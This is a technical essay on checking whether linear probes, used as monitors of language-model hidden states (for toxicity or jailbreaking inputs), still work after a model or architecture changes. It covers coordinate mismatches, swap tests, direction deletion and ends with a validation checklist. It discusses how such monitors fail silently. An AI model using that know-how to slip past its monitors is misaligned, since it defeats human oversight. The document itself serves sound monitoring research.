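Detecting a bad transfer takes fewer labels than training a good probe. By a standard formula for AUROC error, 50 positive and 50 negative examples would be enough to estimate a value of 0.67 to within about 0.11, and so to distinguish the jailbreaking probe on Mistral from the sentiment probe. Setting the alarm threshold can take many more labels. If a monitor is allowed false alarms on only one in a thousand harmless inputs, a sample of 50 harmless inputs will usually produce no false alarms even if the true rate is ten times that limit.

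## Telling a coordinate mismatch from a missing signal

Suppose a toxicity probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on one model and 0.55 on its replacement. The new model may represent toxicity just as clearly in different coordinates. It may instead encode toxicity in a form that no weighted sum can read, as the Othello model does with the colours of pieces. The texts may have changed along with the model, or toxicity may affect the hidden state too little to detect with a few hundred labels. The hidden state at this layer and position may also contain no information about toxicity. If the researcher measures accuracy instead of AUROC, a badly placed threshold could also cause the drop.

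A probe can also read a property that the network does not use, so a probe's success does not show that the network relies on that property.

The table lists the results to expect under each explanation. The gauge-free measure is again the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. The intervention is a swap, in which the researcher replaces the whole hidden state with one from an input that differs only in the property and checks whether the output changes to match. The first four rows assume that the network uses the property at that point.

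| Explanation | Old weights | Refitted linear probe | Higher-degree probe | Gauge-free measure | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different linear coordinates | Usually fail | Works | Works | Same as on the old model | Output changes |
| Nonlinear encoding | Fail | Fails | Works if the degree is high enough | Low | Output changes |
| Shifted data or threshold | Ranking may survive while decisions fail | Works | Works | Same if the states only moved by a constant | Output changes |
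| Small effect on the hidden state | Fail | Near chance, improves with more labels | Needs even more labels | Low | Output can change |
| No information at this point | Fail | Chance | Chance | Same as with shuffled labels | No effect |
| Readable but unused | Work or fail | Works | Works | High | No effect |

If a probe works after refitting, it may have failed originally because of either different coordinates or shifted data. The copies of Pythia-70m that McCann compared partly match the first row, because a single fitted rotation removed much of the mismatch between them.

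### A second measurement with different assumptions

The refitted linear probe and the variance ratio agree in almost every row because both use only weighted sums of the hidden state. If neither detects a signal, the second result adds little evidence, and the network may still encode the property nonlinearly. Confirming a failure requires an independent construction, a second measurement of the same property that does not share the first one's assumption about coordinates.

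Readouts that share an assumption can fail together. In the quarter-turn example, a logistic probe and a difference of class means fitted on the first network would both have weights close to (1, 0), so both would fail on the second network even though the signal is still there. If each method wrongly reports a missing signal in 10% of cases, both are wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when all the errors have the same cause.

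Two probes can also agree on a false positive. If most of the toxic training texts came from one website, two probes trained on them may both detect that website's formatting, even if they use very different algorithms. Agreement between independently constructed probes is better evidence, but it isn't proof, because the probes may share a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Inserting a known change of coordinates

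A researcher can measure how much a readout depends on coordinates by changing them in the architecture where the readout worked:

1. Record the network's outputs and the readout's score on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Choose a matrix D that the architecture permits at that point, such as a rotation of the whole residual stream in an RMSNorm transformer. Put D and its compensation into the weights.
3. Check that the outputs agree up to rounding error. If they do not, the compensation is wrong.
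4. Score the old readout on the new hidden states. Then repeat the whole fitting procedure and score the result.
5. Convert the old weights exactly and check that the original scores return.
6. Repeat with about 20 random choices of D, from small changes to large ones.

For step 5, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives a formula that also covers changes around a centre m. If h′ = m + D(h − m), the probe w·h + c becomes one with weights w′ = D⁻ᵀw and offset c + w·m − w′·m. For a single coordinate with w = 2, c = 1, m = 3 and D = 4, the new weight is 0.5 and the new offset is 1 + 6 − 1.5 = 5.5. A hidden state of 5 becomes 3 + 4 × 2 = 11, and both probes give a score of 11.

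Cain carried out the first three steps on two image classifiers, but then measured cosine similarities and nearest neighbours rather than a trained probe.

A frozen probe should fail after a large random rotation, so its failure only confirms that its weights are tied to one coordinate system. Repeating the fitting procedure after the change is more informative. If the score hardly changes under any permitted D, changes of that kind cannot explain why the procedure fails on the new architecture. Lee and Kondor's retrained linear probes on Pythia-70m would pass this test, but Karasan's principal-component measurement would not.

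If a readout uses only recorded hidden states, multiplying those states by D gives the same numbers as editing the network. It also lets the researcher try stretches that the old architecture does not permit, since the two architectures may differ by such a stretch. Readouts that use later layers, such as the Jacobian lens, require editing the weights.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists two components that can block the compensation: a frozen output matrix tied to the input embedding, and the scale weights of the normalisation steps. Multiplying the last layer's scale weights into the output matrix makes that matrix differ from the embedding, so the software must store the two separately.

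The insertion test shows which coordinate changes could have caused a failure, but not whether any of them did, because the test doesn't involve the new architecture.

### When refitting does not restore the signal

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for signs of a language model's errors that its confidence does not reveal. For each token, Carmichael predicted the model's loss from the probability of its top choice and the length of the hidden state. Carmichael then trained linear probes separately for each model to classify whether the actual loss was above or below this prediction, and calculated the rank correlation between the probes' output and the loss, controlling for confidence and length.

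On the smallest GPT-2, this correction reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60% of the correlation on average. Without it, a refitted probe would have scored well largely by learning the model's confidence, which correlates with the property.

The corrected correlation was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B. Carmichael trained seven probes on each model from different random starts, and the ranges did not overlap (0.225 to 0.288 for Qwen and 0.084 to 0.102 for Llama). A linear change of coordinates alone cannot explain this gap, because refitting the probe can undo such a change. Small neural networks did not close the gap either. On test data, they raised the Llama score from 0.088 to 0.102 at one layer and from 0.104 to 0.147 at another.

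These results are good evidence against a linear mismatch but weaker evidence that the information is missing. Carmichael trained the probes with Adam for 20 epochs and a small weight penalty, so their performance can depend on the scale of the coordinates. In GPT-2, the signal lay along directions in which the hidden states vary little, and gradient-based training learns slowly along them. If Llama's hidden states vary even less along the directions that carry the signal, the same training could miss it. Whitening the hidden states before fitting would test this.

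Too little data can also make a signal seem to be missing. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, probes trained on fewer than 450 tokens per hidden coordinate consistently scored near noise, and a clear signal appeared only above 600. Carmichael reports that the low scores on Llama persisted with much more data, so too little data probably does not explain them.

The labels differ between models too, because each model makes its own errors. The errors that Llama's confidence doesn't predict may be harder to predict from any source. If so, a low score on Llama would not mean that Llama had discarded information that Qwen keeps.

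Carmichael attributes the differences to architecture. The best evidence comes from nine Pythia models with similar training. The three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored 0.100 to 0.106, and the other six scored 0.208 to 0.382. One of the three is a second version of the 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated text. Without it, the eight remaining models form 28 pairs, and the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads differs most from the rest, which gives p = 1/28, or 0.036. However, the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a depth and number of heads. If either pair would have counted as a finding, the probability is 2/28, or about 0.07.

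Training also matters. Probes refitted during the training of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.314 after 1,000 steps and 0.106 at the end, so the architecture can hold the signal. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and hidden coordinates, but probes on them scored 0.313 and 0.093. The title's claim that architecture determines observability is therefore too strong.

### The same symptom with different repairs

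AASIST and SSL-AASIST detect faked speech. Each reduces a few seconds of audio to 160 numbers and applies a linear readout to them. AASIST has about 298,000 parameters, while SSL-AASIST has 318 million, most of them in a pretrained speech encoder. On recordings from a new collection, both failed by rejecting genuine speech. AASIST rejected 70% of it and SSL-AASIST rejected 58%.

An audit of the two detectors compared two simple repairs, each fitted on some of the new recordings and tested on others. One moved the decision threshold, and the other refitted the linear readout, which has 161 parameters for a two-way decision (160 weights and one offset).

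| Error on the new recordings | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| After moving the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| After refitting the readout | 23.0% | 3.0% |

SSL-AASIST still ranked the recordings well, but it needed a threshold of about 0.0003 instead of 0.5. AASIST's threshold and weights were both out of date, and correcting them still left an error of 23%. A new linear probe on the 160 numbers had an AUROC of 0.996 for SSL-AASIST and 0.859 for AASIST, down from nearly 1 for both on the original collection. The audit concluded that AASIST loses information before the readout. But a linear probe cannot distinguish lost information from nonlinearly encoded information, so it would be sensible to try a higher-degree probe before retraining the whole network.

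Only the recordings were new here, so the networks' coordinates had not changed. Refitting still helped, as it would after a rotation of the coordinates. A successful refit is therefore evidence of a coordinate mismatch only if the old and new models processed the same inputs.

The audit also repeated nine tests of AASIST's inner workings on SSL-AASIST. Three conclusions held, one held only under some conditions, and three reversed. The other two tests did not apply to SSL-AASIST. For example, AASIST has internal units for particular sound frequencies, but SSL-AASIST has none, so there was no frequency readout to transfer.

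### A phase transition that came from the probe

A precise, repeatable result can still come from the measuring procedure. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one using a language model that saw only a few neighbouring tokens. Two copies of the ring began with a single token different and used the same random numbers, so any later difference between them came from that token.

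The differences stopped spreading when the sampling temperature fell to a critical value between 0.4343 and 0.4391. Near this value, their behaviour matched a known type of phase transition in physics. For four months, Vera Zúñiga mistook results that the procedure had fixed for properties of language models. Zúñiga has since withdrawn that interpretation of the transition.

The transition occurred because the ring filled with newline characters. With so little context, repeatedly choosing Pythia-410m's most likely token led to a newline from 18 of 24 random starts. Adding one beginning-of-sequence token to the context reduced the most common token's share of the ring from 74% to 24% in the same model. Vera Zúñiga attributes the transition to the probe. This is slightly too strong, because GPT-2 medium did not freeze under the same procedure, and its most common token filled only 15% of the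 ring. The transition needed both a short context and a model that kept returning to one token.

Vera Zúñiga recommends varying the model with the procedure fixed, then varying the procedure with the model fixed. The growth rate of the differences passed one part of this test. Under a fixed procedure, it rose from −0.0185 after 256 training steps of Pythia-410m to +0.0679 after 512, so it responds to training. But it varied by only 0.051 across ten models, while changes to the context length and temperature moved it between 0.122 and 0.804. A measure can therefore help compare checkpoints of one model but be of almost no use for comparing different models.

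For a linear probe, the procedure includes the layer, the preprocessing, the penalty and the labels. The gauge-insertion test is a strict version of the same idea because it changes the coordinates without changing the network's function.

Software errors can also produce convincing false results. In the same project, a ranking function broke ties by position in the list, so a measurement that was always zero appeared to correlate at 0.83 with another quantity. Running an analysis on constant data is an easy way to find such an error.

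### A digit that is present but hard to read

A probe can fail to read information that is certainly present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) took arithmetic word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in one digit, so any difference between the copies' hidden states at the end of the question must come from that digit.

Shalev Merin subtracted the average hidden state of the ten copies from each copy's hidden state and trained a probe to identify the digit. Its average accuracy on new kinds of question was 79 to 88% in three language models and above 90% in a fourth, where chance was 10%. An ordinary probe, which is given one question at a time, reached 12 to 27%. The best of these reached 52%, even with about 45,000 training questions.

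The digit was hard to read because its effect was small. In one model, changing it moved the hidden state only 5 to 7% as much as changing the question did. Comparing copies that differ only in the digit removes the effect of everything else in the question. This can show that the digit is present, but it cannot be used as a monitor, because a real input does not come with nine altered copies.

In the same experiments, changing a colour word in an irrelevant sentence also left a readable trace at the end of the question. A probe for the sum of two numbers may therefore succeed by reading the numbers themselves, even if the model has not added them. Shalev Merin recommends comparing such a probe with one that receives only the inputs.

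### Readable but unused

Shalev Merin also gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which require the model to identify the country without writing its name. Swapping the hidden state at the city's name with one for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82 to 84% of cases. A simple readout at the last token of the prompt identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but swapping the hidden state there had no effect on the answer at any layer tested up to 20. The model used the information about the country only at the city's name, although it was readable at both positions.

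In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found a similar case in small transformers trained to extract digits. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the models had to output the digit at that position, ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. At the token for D, a linear probe predicted the intermediate value N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, which suggests that the models calculate the answer by following the formula.

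Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions receive from the D token with what they receive from it in another problem. If this information included the quotient N/B^D, changing N, B or D in the other problem should have affected the answer. Changing only N or only B never affected it, while changing only D switched the answer to that of the other problem in 99.8% of cases. The output positions therefore received D itself from this token, not the quotient. The quotient was also fairly easy to read in untrained copies of the network, so high probe accuracy was weak evidence that the models had learned to calculate it.

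A swap tests only the route that the researcher changes, and the model may use the same property elsewhere. The swap can also combine hidden states that never occur together in normal use. Blocking a route completely is more disruptive, and Darade and Thorat warn that it can put a model in an unnatural state.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

A common test of whether a model uses a property is to delete the direction that a probe found. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the hidden state becomes

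h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The old probe can no longer detect the property, and many researchers treat the resulting drop in accuracy as a measure of how much the model depends on that property.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each deletion, and it recovered almost all of the original accuracy. In a transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, accuracy was 100% both before the deletion and with the new probe afterward. In a Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, accuracy was 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

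Suppose a hidden state (y, y) stores the same value twice and a probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y. If the next layer uses the first entry, the model fails even though y is still in the hidden state. If the next layer uses the second entry, the model succeeds, but this does not show that it can work without y.

The deletion also depends on coordinates. For example, deleting the direction of the probe a + b, which has weights (1, 1), from the state (1, 1) gives (0, 0). If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten, the state becomes (1, 10) and the equivalent probe has weights (1, 0.1). Deleting that probe's direction and converting back to the original coordinates gives about (−0.98, 0.98). The probe's score is zero in both cases, but a later neuron that reads the second coordinate receives 0 in the first and 0.98 in the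 second. Rotations do not cause this problem, so the deletion is well defined within one RMSNorm residual stream but not in a comparison between architectures that may differ by a stretch.

Jiang instead deletes one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until linear probes fail or the number of deletions reaches a limit. As a control, Jiang deletes the same number of random directions. On two tasks, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78 to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%.

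This result is less surprising than it looks, because in most of those cases Jiang deleted directions after the last layer, where a typical model has only a normalisation step and a linear output matrix left to apply. If no linear probe can read the answer there, the output matrix can hardly read it either. Repeated deletion can also damage a model for unrelated reasons. On the bracket task, Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions, and deleting 100 random directions instead removed 31 to 64% of the above-chance accuracy.

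Linear deletion can also leave the information in a nonlinear form. In one Mamba run, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Either the model used a nonlinear trace of the answer or the new probe missed a linear one.

### A validation procedure for a new architecture

The order below puts cheap checks first and leaves claims about what the model uses until last.

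1. Confirm that the recorded hidden state is the intended one by passing it through the remaining layers and checking that the model's output returns. Jiang notes that a Mamba block returns its new contribution separately from the running stream. Recording only the stream gives the state from one block earlier, which differs from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at the ends.
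2. Test the procedure on known answers. It should find a property that is certainly present, such as the current token at an early layer, and score at chance on shuffled labels. An untrained copy of the network shows how much a probe can read without any learning.
3. Run the gauge-insertion test on the old architecture. If repeating the fit gives different results in different coordinates, fix the procedure before using it on the new one.
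4. Give both models the same inputs. If the widths match, apply the old weights and report the AUROC separately from accuracy at the old threshold. A high AUROC with poor accuracy suggests that the threshold needs to move.
5. Refit the linear probe at several layers, with and without whitening, and plot its score against the number of labels. If it recovers on the same inputs, a coordinate mismatch is a likely explanation. If the score is still rising, collect more labels before calling the signal absent.
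6. If the linear probe still fails, try a higher-degree probe and a different description of the property. Then compare inputs that differ only in the property. If the hidden states do not differ beyond rounding error, the information is not at that layer and position for those inputs, and it is worth looking elsewhere in the network.
7. If a probe succeeds, check for correlates. Compare it with a probe that receives only the inputs, and with one that receives only the model's confidence. Add an independent construction and test it on known answers too.
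8. If the claim is that the model uses the property, swap whole hidden states between inputs that differ only in that property. Include a swap that should change the answer and one that should not. Test smaller sets of directions only after the whole-state swap has an effect, and compare them with random sets of the same size. After any deletion, refit the probe.
9. Set the final threshold on labelled inputs like those the monitor will see, and measure its error on separate ones. A transferred probe needs this step even if its original set of probes covers it well. Repeat the check whenever the model or the inputs change.
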